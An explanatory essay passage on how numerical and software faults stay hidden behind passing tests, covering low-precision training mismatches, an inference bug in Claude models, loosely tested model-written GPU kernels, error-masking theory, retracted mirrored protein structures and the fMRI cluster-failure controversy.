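This experiment isolates the cause less precisely than Qiu and Yao's, because changing the format affects nearly every operation at once. The mismatch grew before each collapse, but Qi and colleagues could only suggest why. FP16 also can't represent numbers above about 65,500, so very large models may produce values outside its range.

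Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs that both return BF16 numbers can produce different values if one rounds an intermediate result to BF16 and the other keeps it in 32 bits. An interface contract that specifies only the output format therefore allows a mismatch. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes weight updates that are lost to rounding. It also cites a paper that diagnoses the mismatch differently, as an optimization problem, and corrects it by adjusting the size of the training steps.

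### A workaround that hid a second fault

Faults in the software that runs a model can degrade its answers even when the weights are correct. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One of them began with a difference in precision.

Claude chooses the next token by calculating a probability for every candidate and picking at random from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, the model calculated these probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the XLA compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then rank the candidates differently, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for one symptom, which appeared when the model was set to always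 choose the most likely token.

In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing that the rewrite had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding another fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. The routine was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Like the accounting library's half-cent correction, the workaround had become entrenched, but here the trouble came from removing it while it was still needed.

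InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It probably also affected some requests to two larger models. Engineers had trouble reproducing it because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, a form of masking. The company switched to an exact routine and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which made the models slightly slower.

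People wrote XLA, which is older than coding agents. It is less clear how much of the new token-selection code Claude wrote, since Anthropic's engineers were using Claude to write code by then.

### Wrong kernels that pass the test

Flash attention is a kernel, a small program that performs an operation on a GPU. Language models now write kernels too. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested five model setups on KernelBench, a standard benchmark in which a model writes replacements for operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has since superseded, wrote kernels that passed the correctness test on 91.1% of the problems, compared with 30.4% for the best model with downloadable weights.

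The test itself was less reliable than these figures suggest. In BF16, it accepts a number if its difference from PyTorch's result is at most 0.01 plus 1% of that result. On four of the 60 problems, the correct numbers are so small that a kernel could return nothing but zeros and pass. (Agarwal and colleagues left these four out of the percentages.)

One of the four is softmax, the operation that turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row in the problem has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct probability is about 0.0000025. One model-written kernel divided each row into chunks of 1,024 entries and made each chunk add up to 1, so the whole row added up to 384. Its typical output was 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, so the error was well within the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues regarded this kernel as their best result for two days. Another kernel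 wrote only 0.3% of its output, and the benchmark recorded it as 283 times faster than PyTorch. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

A much larger audit found that such cases are common. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 model-written kernels that another system had already accepted. They varied the dimensions and precision of the inputs, tried extreme values, and repeated runs to check that the results stayed the same. KernelBench's test passed 1,487 kernels that failed at least one of these checks, while only 14 kernels failed KernelBench's test but passed all the checks. Overall, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% failed in a way that would count as an error at any tolerance.

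Most of the kernels in the 39.5% failed because they returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns infinity or "not a number". Whether that counts as a fault depends on the interface contract. A program that relies on "not a number" as a warning, as with the variance of −8, loses that warning, but the difference has no effect if the program never passes invalid inputs to the kernel. Without the check for this difference, the figure falls to 8.7%. Even so, 42.9% of the kernels failed at least one of the remaining checks, although many of those failures depend on a tolerance.

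Of the kernels eligible for one check, 13.8% kept a running total in half precision where the original used 32 bits. A half-precision total that goes up by 1 at a time stops growing at 2,048. Because such errors accumulate, a kernel can be accurate on a short test input and badly wrong on a long one.

The audited kernels come from a collection of examples for training other models to write kernels, so a model trained on a faulty one could also learn to repeat the fault. These results may not apply to other collections. Among 213 kernels from a different system, Shah and Shrestha found only one that failed their basic test of values. A fifth of the kernels had other failures not due to low precision, mostly because they worked only for inputs of particular dimensions.

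Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, shows how the choice of test input can hide a bug. He planted nine bugs typical of language models in working kernels. A test with one input size and a loose tolerance missed all nine, but he caught them all by varying the sizes and comparing the results with a more precise calculation. One buggy softmax kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at awkward ones. Because Sarkar planted the bugs himself, his results don't measure how often models make them.

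Loose tolerances are also common in tests of hand-written kernels. *Beyond atol and rtol* examined the history of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, allowed an error of 0.5 and missed a bug that caused reads from the wrong place in memory. A test in another library allows an error of 10,000.

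Developers have some reason to loosen test tolerances. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs in one library, often because the PyTorch result used for comparison was the less accurate of the two. In one case the correct gradient was 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch returned 0.0018158, so the test rejected the more accurate result. The right tolerance also varies with the input, and correct versions of one kernel needed a tolerance 20 times larger for some inputs than for others.

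How far a faulty model-written kernel could spread depends on which operations people let models rewrite. In the language models that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, most of the running time goes to matrix multiplication and attention, for which experts have already written very fast kernels. The operations that a model could plausibly speed up account for only 9% to 17% of the time, compared with 58% when running a recommendation system. There is therefore less incentive to replace kernels in language models, but a bad replacement could still do great harm, because softmax and normalization are among the replaceable operations and every later layer depends on their results. In Qiu and Yao's experiment, a slight bias in a single layer ruined the whole training run. None of these kernel studies followed a faulty model-written kernel into a trained model, so the claim that one could cause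 a similar failure is still an inference from the arithmetic.

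## Why do tests in higher layers miss an error below them?

The faulty softmax kernel passed its test because the tolerance was too loose. But even thousands of tests that accept only the exact answer can miss a fault. Tests of a layered program often check only the top layer's output, and a fault several layers down changes that output only under certain conditions.

### Three conditions for a failure

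*A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) develops a method for finding the places in a program where faults can easily hide. The method is based on a model in which a fault causes a failure only if the program runs the faulty line (execution), the line produces a wrong value (infection), and the wrong value reaches the output (propagation). *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller) traces this model to testing research of the 1980s.

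The error in the half-cent helper causes no failure if a program never calls the helper (no execution), if every price is in whole cents (no infection), or if later rounding hides the missing cent (no propagation).

Suppose half of a program's inputs make it run a faulty line, the line produces a wrong value in 10% of those cases, and 2% of the wrong values reach the output. The chance that a random input causes a failure is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If people use the program a million times, they will get about 1,000 wrong results.

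A tester may have no reason to suspect this. About 500 of the 1,000 tests run the faulty line, so a coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests run, counts it as tested. As Voas and Miller point out, faults can be harder to detect in a program without branches or loops than in a more complicated one, even though a single test covers every line. Checking the value right after the faulty line is much more effective, because the error no longer has to propagate to be detected. Each test then has a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and 100 tests all miss it only 0.6% of the time.

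The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. The Patriot's clock error grew with running time, so no number of five-minute tests would have exposed it. A coding agent that writes both a routine and its tests may overlook the same case in both.

A tester can estimate these probabilities for undiscovered faults by planting mistakes. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes a technique for this, named after propagation, infection and execution. The tester first counts how often random inputs reach a line. The tester then alters the line slightly, for example by using the wrong operator, and counts how often the resulting value changes. If it changes in 345 of 1,000 cases, the estimated chance of infection is 0.345. To estimate propagation, the tester overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the program finish. If the output changes in 3 of 10 such runs, the estimate is 0.3.

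The technique doesn't require knowing the correct output, because it compares the program only with altered versions of itself. Its weakness is that the planted mistakes may not resemble the ones programmers make, and Voas concedes in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* that choosing representative mistakes is subjective. He also concludes that passing tests are weaker evidence of correctness when a program hides faults more easily.

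### How a later step erases a wrong value

*Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) gives an example of two lines of code. The first should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the second line replaces it with the remainder after division by 4.

| Input | Correct value after line 1 | Faulty value after line 1 | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
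| −5 | −3 | −15 | −3 | −15 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

With an input of 1, the faulty line gives the right value, so there is no infection. With an input of 3, it gives 9 instead of 5, but both leave a remainder of 1. Every larger odd number also gives a wrong value with the right remainder, so a tester who tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 99 would see five correct answers.

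Clark and Hierons call it a collision when two different values lead to the same output. Masking always involves a collision between a right value and a wrong one, so a step that gives every input a different output can't mask anything. The size of the error may not matter. An exact test can still detect an error after a step halves it, but taking a remainder can erase a large error and leave a small one. So a low condition number doesn't show whether a step masks errors.

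Some steps cause more collisions than others. Voas and Miller estimated the risk from the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. Clark and Hierons proposed a finer measure, the amount of information the step destroys. They measure information as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If n inputs are equally likely, and mᵢ of them lead to output i, the loss is

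(1/n) × (sum of mᵢ log₂ mᵢ over all outputs)

Suppose a step has six equally likely inputs and two outputs, A and B. If three inputs lead to each output, the step loses 1.585 of the original 2.585 bits of information. If one input leads to A and five lead to B, it loses 1.935 bits. The ratio of inputs to outputs is 3 in both cases, but if a fault replaces the right input with one of the other five at random, the output stays the same, hiding the mistake, 40% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

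In simulations that grouped up to 100 million inputs at random, the information loss correlated with the chance of a collision at above 0.96, while the simple ratio correlated at 0.58 to 0.89. These simulations compared formulas and did not run any programs. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation*, later showed that the information loss measure can't fairly compare programs with different sets of inputs, so they rescaled it. When Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) planted faults in programs, the rescaled measure correlated strongly with how often masking occurred.

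Higher layers tend to destroy information because they are meant to summarize. When the forecasting program rounds profit to the nearest thousand dollars, 100,000 different amounts in cents produce the same printed figure, a loss of 16.6 bits. A test that checks only whether the company made a profit discards even more. Voas and Miller noticed that detecting faults conflicts with the standard design rule of hiding a module's internal workings from the code that uses it. Hiding them makes the module easier to change, but it also conceals values that could reveal a fault.

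### How often masking happens

In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) ran 7,140,000 tests on 30 programs with planted faults. On average, about one test in ten produced a wrong internal value but a correct output. The rate varied widely between programs. Ibias, Hierons and Núñez cite an earlier experiment in which 13% of the programs masked the error in at least 60% of their tests.

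Most of this research used planted faults. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues used 386 real faults from six Java projects. They first tested the faulty routines separately, aiming for about 1,000 tests of each. In 53.8% of the 258,372 runs, the fault had a visible effect outside the routine. In the rest, the faulty code never produced a wrong value, so they found no masking, where a wrong value inside a routine disappears before it has a visible effect outside. When they planted faults in a sample of the same routines, masking occurred in 3.7% of the runs.

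Real faults were harder to mask partly because they were often close to the routine's output. In 35% of the routines, the programmers had fixed the bug by changing what the routine returned or by adding a condition for returning early. No later step inside those routines could hide the mistake.

Results differed for a whole program. Jahangirova and colleagues fed files from 15 popular JavaScript projects to Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript code to make it smaller, and compared its output with and without each fault. Of the 528 runs that reached a fault, 80.3% produced a different output and 11.4% produced a wrong intermediate value but the same output. This agrees with the idea that masking needs a chain of later steps, but the 11.4% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one program and a single fault accounted for 41 of the 60 masked runs.

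Not running the faulty code was a much bigger obstacle than masking. The JavaScript files reached only 22 of the 132 faults in Closure Compiler, so they could not have revealed the other 110 even with a perfect check of every intermediate value. The experiment probably understates masking, because a collection of repaired bugs includes only those that somebody noticed. Humans wrote all the programs, and the rates may differ in code that agents write.

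### How errors pass between modules

A developer can't tell from an average rate of masking which parts of a program let errors through. In *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri measured how readily errors pass through each module. They defined error permeability as the probability that an error in a given input of a module causes an error in a given output.

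Researchers tested software for stopping aircraft on short runways and aircraft carriers. An incoming aircraft pulls a cable from two rotating drums, and the software uses the rotation of a drum to decide how much pressure to apply. In each run, the researchers changed one bit of one 16-bit input. They did this for each of the 16 bits, at ten moments, in 25 simulated landings, which made 4,000 runs per input. They compared every run with an error-free one.

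Permeability, the probability that an error in an input changes the output, ranged from 0 to 1 across the 25 pairs of inputs and outputs. On one route, the permeability was 0.480 from the rotation sensor's reading to the pulse count and 0.477 from the pulse count to the target pressure. The last two steps, which adjust the target and set the valve, had permeabilities of 0.884 and 0.860. Multiplying the four gives 0.174, so about five in six errors in the sensor's reading would not reach the valve by this route.

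The same error can take other routes. *EPIC* (Hiller, Jhumka and Suri) proposes a formula for combining them, which gives 0.32 for the four routes from this sensor to the valve. The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but they seldom are, so *EPIC* uses such figures to rank signals rather than to predict failure rates.

Permeability measures how often errors get through a module, and the condition number measures how much they grow. One module might pass on every error but shrink it, while another stops 99 errors in 100 and magnifies the remaining one a thousandfold. Errors that rarely propagate can therefore do severe damage. Even a permeability of 0 doesn't prove that an error is harmless, because the module may store the wrong value and use it later.

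Changing one binary digit is also a poor imitation of a programming mistake. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues planted more than 10,000 coding mistakes in components of ten C and C++ programs and examined the data the components returned to their callers. Some of that data was wrong in 31.8% of the experiments, or 55.6% when they excluded mistakes that had no effect on the component. Components often returned wrong data without an error code or other warning, and most of the wrong values were only slightly off. A caller that checks for impossible values would accept many of them.

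### The mirrored proteins

In 2006 and 2007, Geoffrey Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that move molecules across bacterial membranes. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reconstructed how a reversed sign went undetected through all five, which appeared over four years.

Chang's group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers aim X-rays at a crystal of the protein and measure the brightness of the spots that the scattered rays make on a detector. To turn the spots into a map of the protein's electrons, they also need the relative timing of the waves, called the phases, which the detector can't record. One way to recover the phases is to add heavy atoms, such as mercury or osmium, to the crystal. These atoms make the two spots in certain pairs differ slightly in brightness. The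 size of the differences helps locate the heavy atoms, and the sign distinguishes the protein from its mirror image.

An in-house program converted the brightness measurements into the form that later programs needed. It swapped the two measurements in each pair, so the difference between them kept its size but changed sign.

The sizes of the differences fit the true arrangement of heavy atoms and its mirror image equally well, so crystallographers routinely try both and keep the one that gives a readable map. With correct data, that is the true arrangement. The swapped data would have produced an unreadable map with the true arrangement but gave a readable one with the mirror image, so this routine step hid the error. The resulting map was a mirror image too.

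To see whether the usual statistics would reveal the problem, Jeffrey took good data for two other proteins, deliberately reversed the signs and processed both versions with standard software. Two of the scores he compared describe how clear and how self-consistent the map is, and higher is better for both:

| Protein | Signs | Contrast | Pseudo-free correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC159 | Correct | 0.49 | 73.5% |
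| MC159 | Reversed | 0.49 | 73.6% |
| S2P | Correct | 0.76 | 64.8% |
| S2P | Reversed | 0.76 | 64.3% |

When Jeffrey combined the MC159 data with the wrong arrangement of heavy atoms, the correlation fell to between 53% and 58%. The scores can detect a mismatch between the data and the heavy atoms, but they can't show that both are mirrored. A second software package behaved the same way because it too started from the swapped data.

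The shape of the protein should have revealed the error. Protein helices normally twist to the right, so in a mirrored map they twist to the left. How visible the twist is depends on the map's resolution, the size of the smallest visible detail, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The direction was clear in the MC159 map, at 1.8 ångströms, and still visible in the S2P map, at 3.8. When Jeffrey recalculated the S2P map at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA paper, the direction became very difficult to see. At that resolution a helix looks much like a plain rod, so the right and wrong shapes collide in Clark and Hierons's sense.

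Chang's group fitted a model with normal, right-handed helices into the mirrored map, which put nearly every atom in the wrong place. The error showed in the free R factor, which measures how badly a model predicts data held back from the fitting. The first MsbA model had a free R factor of 45%, the worst among published structures of similar resolution, which averaged 33%.

The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 slightly different copies of the model at once. The free R factor fell to 38%. But 16 copies have 16 times as many adjustable numbers, and there were already too few data to fit one copy. The gap between the free R factor and the same measure for the fitted data grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, a sign that the model was fitting noise.

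Two other choices also improved the scores. The group selected the held-back data at random, but the crystals contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, so the held-back data were related to the fitted data and were not an independent test. For at least three of the later structures, the group also discarded the weakest measurements. Doing the same to the corrected MsbA data lowers the R factors by up to 4 points but removes up to 32% of the measurements.

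| Structure | Free R factor, wrong | Free R factor, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 38% | 31% |
| MsbA from *Salmonella* | 33% | 36% |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35% | 36% |
| EmrE alone | 35% | 36% |

In three of these four cases, the wrong structure has the better score. Comparison with a known protein would not have identified the correct structure either. Part of MsbA resembles a protein called HisP, and the wrong *Salmonella* structure matched HisP more closely than the corrected one does. Jeffrey suggests that this test may be biased, since researchers knew of the resemblance before anyone built the models.

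The experimental data for each new structure could have exposed the mistake, but the group's earlier structures influenced how it interpreted the new maps. Other researchers revealed the errors in work published in 2006. By then the wrong structures had affected research in other laboratories.

The reversed sign was fully present in the published structures and absent only from the quality scores, which depended on the size of the differences. In Hiller and colleagues' terms, the permeability was close to 1 on the route to the structures and close to 0 on the route to the scores that people used to judge them. Masking protects users when the wrong value no longer matters to the result, but it harms them when it removes only the warning signs, because they then have good reasons to trust a wrong result.

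Even the protective kind of masking lasts only while callers use the value in the same way. Jahangirova and colleagues compare masked faults to "nasty unexploded mines". If the company adds a program that checks the ledger against the bank balance to the cent, the helper's fault will cause failures at once, even though nobody has changed the helper.

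## How much did the fMRI software errors distort published findings?

The reversed sign in Chang's program spoiled five papers from one research group. In July 2016 the press reported a software error that seemed to affect thousands of groups. *Wired*'s headline, one of several that the blogger Neuroskeptic collected for *Discover* magazine, was "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". The bug had a fairly small effect on the results. Most of the trouble came from an assumption about noise shared by the developers of three separate software packages.

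### How the software tests a cluster

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the software tests each one separately for activity related to a task. Voxels three millimetres across require roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If no voxel responds to the task and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 500 voxels will still look active.

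Researchers could demand much stronger evidence from every voxel, but they would then miss many real effects. Most of them test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead:

1. The software keeps every voxel that passes a first threshold, usually p = 0.01 (one voxel in 100 passes by chance) or the stricter p = 0.001 (one in 1,000).
2. It groups the surviving voxels that touch each other into clusters.
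3. It estimates how large the biggest cluster would be in a brain with no real effect, and finds the size that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.
4. It reports the clusters above that size.

The 5% is the chance of getting at least one false cluster anywhere in the brain. The third step is the difficult one because noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, and the further this correlation extends, the larger the clusters that arise by chance. Of the three most common packages, SPM and FSL calculate the size limit with formulas from random field theory, while AFNI has a program, 3dClustSim, that simulates noise many times and measures the clusters.

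### Scans of people doing nothing

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested all three packages in *Cluster failure* (2016). They used scans of 499 healthy people from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu who had rested in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if these people had performed a task, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest. Some analyses looked for activity in a random group of people, and others compared two random groups. Since nobody had performed the task, any cluster the software reported was a false positive.

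"Cluster failure" (2016) reports 1,000 random analyses for each combination of software and settings, about 3 million in all, and counts how many produced at least one false positive. A sound method should produce one in about 5% of analyses. Tests of single voxels met this standard and were often stricter than necessary, but tests of clusters failed it. At the looser threshold for defining clusters, most combinations gave false clusters in 15% to 40% of analyses, and at the stricter one in 5% to 15%. The worst combination, which used FSL, reached 70%.

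A false-positive rate of 30% is the chance that a study of a non-existent effect will find something, not the share of published findings that are false. Suppose 50 of 100 studies look for real effects and all of them succeed. The other 50 produce 15 false findings, so 15 of the 65 positive studies (23%) are wrong. If only ten of the 100 studies look for an effect that doesn't exist, and the other 90 succeed, 3 of the 93 positive studies (3%) are wrong. Scans of resting people can't show which case is closer to the truth.

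### Zeros at the edge of the grid

3dClustSim starts with a grid of independent random numbers with a variance of 1. It blurs the grid until the noise is as smooth as the noise in the scans. Blurring averages neighbouring numbers, which reduces their variance, so the program multiplies every number by a constant to bring the variance back to 1.

Near the edges, the program was averaging in zeros from outside the grid. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an early version of the study, describes two consequences. First, the edge values were too small, which lowered the measured variance of the whole grid and made the constant too large. This made the noise in the interior too large, which by itself would have produced bigger chance clusters and made the test too strict. Second, clusters rarely formed near the edges,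 as if the brain were smaller than it is, and this made the test too lenient. The two effects partly offset each other, leaving the size limit slightly too low. In one example, repairing the fault raised the limit by 15%.

The fault had been in the software for 15 years when the AFNI team repaired it in May 2015, after hearing about it from Eklund's group. The new version simulates a larger grid, blurs it and cuts off the edges. The team classed the repair as minor in AFNI's public change log.

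The AFNI team then measured the difference the repair made by repeating part of the experiment with 198 of the Beijing scans, using 3dClustSim as it was before and after the repair (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*).

| False-positive rate | Looser threshold (0.01) | Stricter threshold (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 5% | 5% |
| Typical range across packages | 15–40% | 5–15% |
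| Eklund's example, before the repair | 31.0% | 11.5% |
| Eklund's example, after the repair | 27.1% | 8.6% |
| Added by the fault in AFNI's rerun | under about 3–5 points | under 1–2 points |

The typical ranges are Cox and colleagues' summary of Eklund's own results, leaving out one unusually cautious FSL option. (Their shorter letter, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), puts the first range at 20% to 40%.)

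The AFNI team had a reason to play down the fault because it was assessing its own software. But Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, agreed that the effect was minor and regretted that the press had concentrated on it. Their example in the table supports this at the looser threshold, where the fault accounts for 3.9 of the 26 percentage points above the intended rate, or 15% of the excess. At the stricter threshold, the excess is much smaller, at 6.5 points, but the fault accounts for 2.9 of them, or 45%.

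The two teams disagreed more about how to summarize the results. Cox and colleagues objected that the much-quoted 70% error rate was the worst of more than 3,000 results and did not come from AFNI. They also disputed the claim that AFNI's error rates were "particularly high". Eklund's group pointed to a setting in which AFNI's rates were 23% to 31%, compared with 13% to 20% for SPM and 14% to 18% for FSL. They conceded, though, that AFNI was not worse in every setting and that quoting the highest rate had given too pessimistic a picture.

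### A curve with too short a tail

All three packages also relied on an assumption about how quickly the correlation in the noise fades with distance. They used a Gaussian curve, in which the correlation between two voxels a distance r apart is

f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where b sets the width. In real scans, the correlation falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits better:

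h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c)

Here a is the weight of the Gaussian part, and c determines how slowly the tail fades. With illustrative values of a = 0.7, b = 5 mm and c = 10 mm, the two curves compare as follows:

| Distance | Gaussian curve | Mixed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 mm | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 15 mm | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 20 mm | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

A programmer who checked only neighbouring voxels would see no problem, but at 20 mm the mixed correlation is more than 100 times the Gaussian one. This long tail links distant voxels, so chance clusters grow larger than the Gaussian curve predicts and the minimum cluster size based on that curve is too low. This matters most at the looser threshold, where clusters are large enough for the tail to affect them. When the AFNI team put the mixed curve into 3dClustSim, the false-positive rate at the looser threshold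 fell by much more than it had when they repaired the fault. At the stricter threshold, the two changes had about the same effect.

Noise is smoother in some regions of the brain than in others, but the packages also assumed it was equally smooth throughout. Eklund and colleagues found that false clusters were most common in the smoother regions. The permutation test, an alternative method, needs neither assumption. To compare two groups, it repeatedly reassigns people to the groups at random and records the largest cluster each time, so the noise comes from the real scans. This method gave the intended 5% false positive rate when comparing groups, but it sometimes failed for single groups, with rates of up to 40%.

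In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), SPM developers Flandin and Friston argued that the formulas had failed only where experts already knew they were inexact. The formulas are approximations that hold at strict thresholds, and p = 0.001 is usually strict enough. When they repeated the comparison of two groups at that threshold, with voxels close to their original size, SPM's error rates were acceptable. In a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) likewise reported that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software converts the scans.

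This defence works better for the mathematics than for the software built on it. The formulas' interface contract includes a minimum strictness for the threshold, yet FSL's default was 0.01. A survey recorded the software and threshold used in 480 studies. Of the 68 that used FSL, 53 had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM, whose default is 0.001. FSL accounted for 14% of all the studies but 46% of those with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Many researchers probably just used their software's default.

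Flandin and Friston also objected that Eklund's group had given everyone in an analysis the same imaginary task schedule. If people's brains happened to follow a similar pattern, the software might be detecting something real. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, therefore added two designs, each with two imaginary tasks and longer rests. One of these designs gave each person a different schedule. The false-positive rates did not fall, and with individual schedules they were, if anything, slightly higher.

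In the new experiments, the researchers traced the permutation test's failures to signals from large veins and other bodily noise, which appeared in the same places in many people and so looked like activity shared by the group. After they cleaned the scans and tested for both increases and decreases, the permutation test's false-positive rate was close to 5% for all three cities, although the Oulu scans needed specially trained cleaning software. The same cleaning did not bring the rate for FSL's standard method down to 5%.

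Lowering the permitted false-positive rate for clusters from 5% to 1% also helped less than expected. The change should have removed four-fifths of the false positives, but in 18,000 analyses with FSL it removed only about 31%.

### From 40,000 papers to 3,500

The original paper said its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". This was roughly the number of papers that mentioned fMRI in their title or abstract, whatever method they used. In a 2017 letter, *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann blamed the overstatement and the headlines for casting doubt on the whole technique.

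Nichols soon regretted the number. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), from his blog, explains that the journal at first declined to print a correction, because it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results. Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting, based on two surveys of the literature:

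| Papers | Share of previous row | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mention fMRI in the title or abstract | | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 |
| Correct for the large number of tests | 59% | 18,880 |
| Do so by cluster size | 79% | 14,915 |
| Use a threshold of 0.01 or looser | 24% | 3,579 |

The 2018 study used a narrower search, which found 23,000 papers, and estimated that about 2,500 of them had used the worst setting. The calculation in its preprint, *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018), omits the 80% step, perhaps because the search already excluded some reviews. With that step, the estimate would be about 2,060. Both estimates extrapolate from surveys of papers from 2007 to 2012 to the whole literature, so they show only the order of magnitude.

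Of the 480 surveyed studies, 57 used AFNI. At that rate, the AFNI fault would have reached roughly 1,800 of the 14,915 papers. Only about 560 of those would have used the looser threshold, where the fault had the largest effect. SPM, FSL and AFNI together would account for about 13,100 papers, so the Gaussian assumption would have reached more than seven times as many papers as the fault.

This may understate the use of 3dClustSim. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015) describes a growing number of papers that used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis but switched to AFNI's tool to set the size limit. It attributes the tool's appeal to the "better results" it produced by being too lenient. The post gives no count, but the explanation is plausible, because researchers who try several tools and keep the one that finds the most clusters will favour a tool that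 finds too many.

Nichols was surprised by how many papers had made no correction at all, about 13,000 by the same calculation. Some used a rule of thumb that accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels. When Eklund and colleagues combined this rule with the stricter threshold, most of the software gave false clusters in 50% to 90% of analyses. Cox and colleagues traced the rule to a study with a different threshold and much larger voxels. Researchers had copied the ten-voxel minimum without adjusting it for voxel size. Ten voxels had a volume of about 610 cubic millimetres in the original study, compared with only 80 in Eklund and colleagues' test.

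None of these totals is a count of false findings. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada tried to identify which older results deserve trust in a letter printed with Brown and Behrmann's. They took scans of people performing real tasks and compared the clusters that passed the standard test with those that passed a permutation-based test designed to limit the proportion of false clusters. Nearly all the clusters found at the stricter threshold passed both tests. At the looser threshold, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 reliably passed both. Eklund and colleagues warned that this cutoff might not apply to studies with other software, scanners or group sizes. Confirming an older result would require reanalysing the original scans, which most research groups never archived.

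### What exposed each mistake

Eklund's group noticed that AFNI gave more false positives than the other packages in some settings, and found the fault by reading its open-source code. Comparing packages could not have exposed the Gaussian assumption in this way, because all three relied on it and their errors went in the same direction. With this kind of correlated failure, agreement between SPM and FSL would have looked like confirmation.

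Researchers had mostly validated these methods with simulations, which were not a reliable check either. A method that assumes noise follows a Gaussian curve will pass if the simulated noise does. The assumption failed on real scans for which the researchers knew the right answer, but such scans became available in large numbers only when laboratories began sharing their data.

The assumption was also harder to repair than the fault, which the AFNI team fixed by padding a grid. Replacing the Gaussian curve lowered the error rates, but they stayed above 5% for tasks in long blocks, partly because the smoothness of the noise also depends on how quickly it varies over time. AFNI's new permutation method brought the rates close to 5%, but it is impractical for some complicated studies. Many users also kept their old settings. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI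 Studies*, which covers papers from early 2017, found that only about 23% of the studies that used FSL had a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with about 20% in the earlier survey.

At the stricter threshold, the fault and the Gaussian assumption distorted AFNI's results by similar amounts. The assumption did more damage overall because it had a larger effect at the looser threshold, it was present in several packages, and agreement among those packages looked like confirmation. A developer who ranks mistakes by their effect on a single program would miss the last two reasons.

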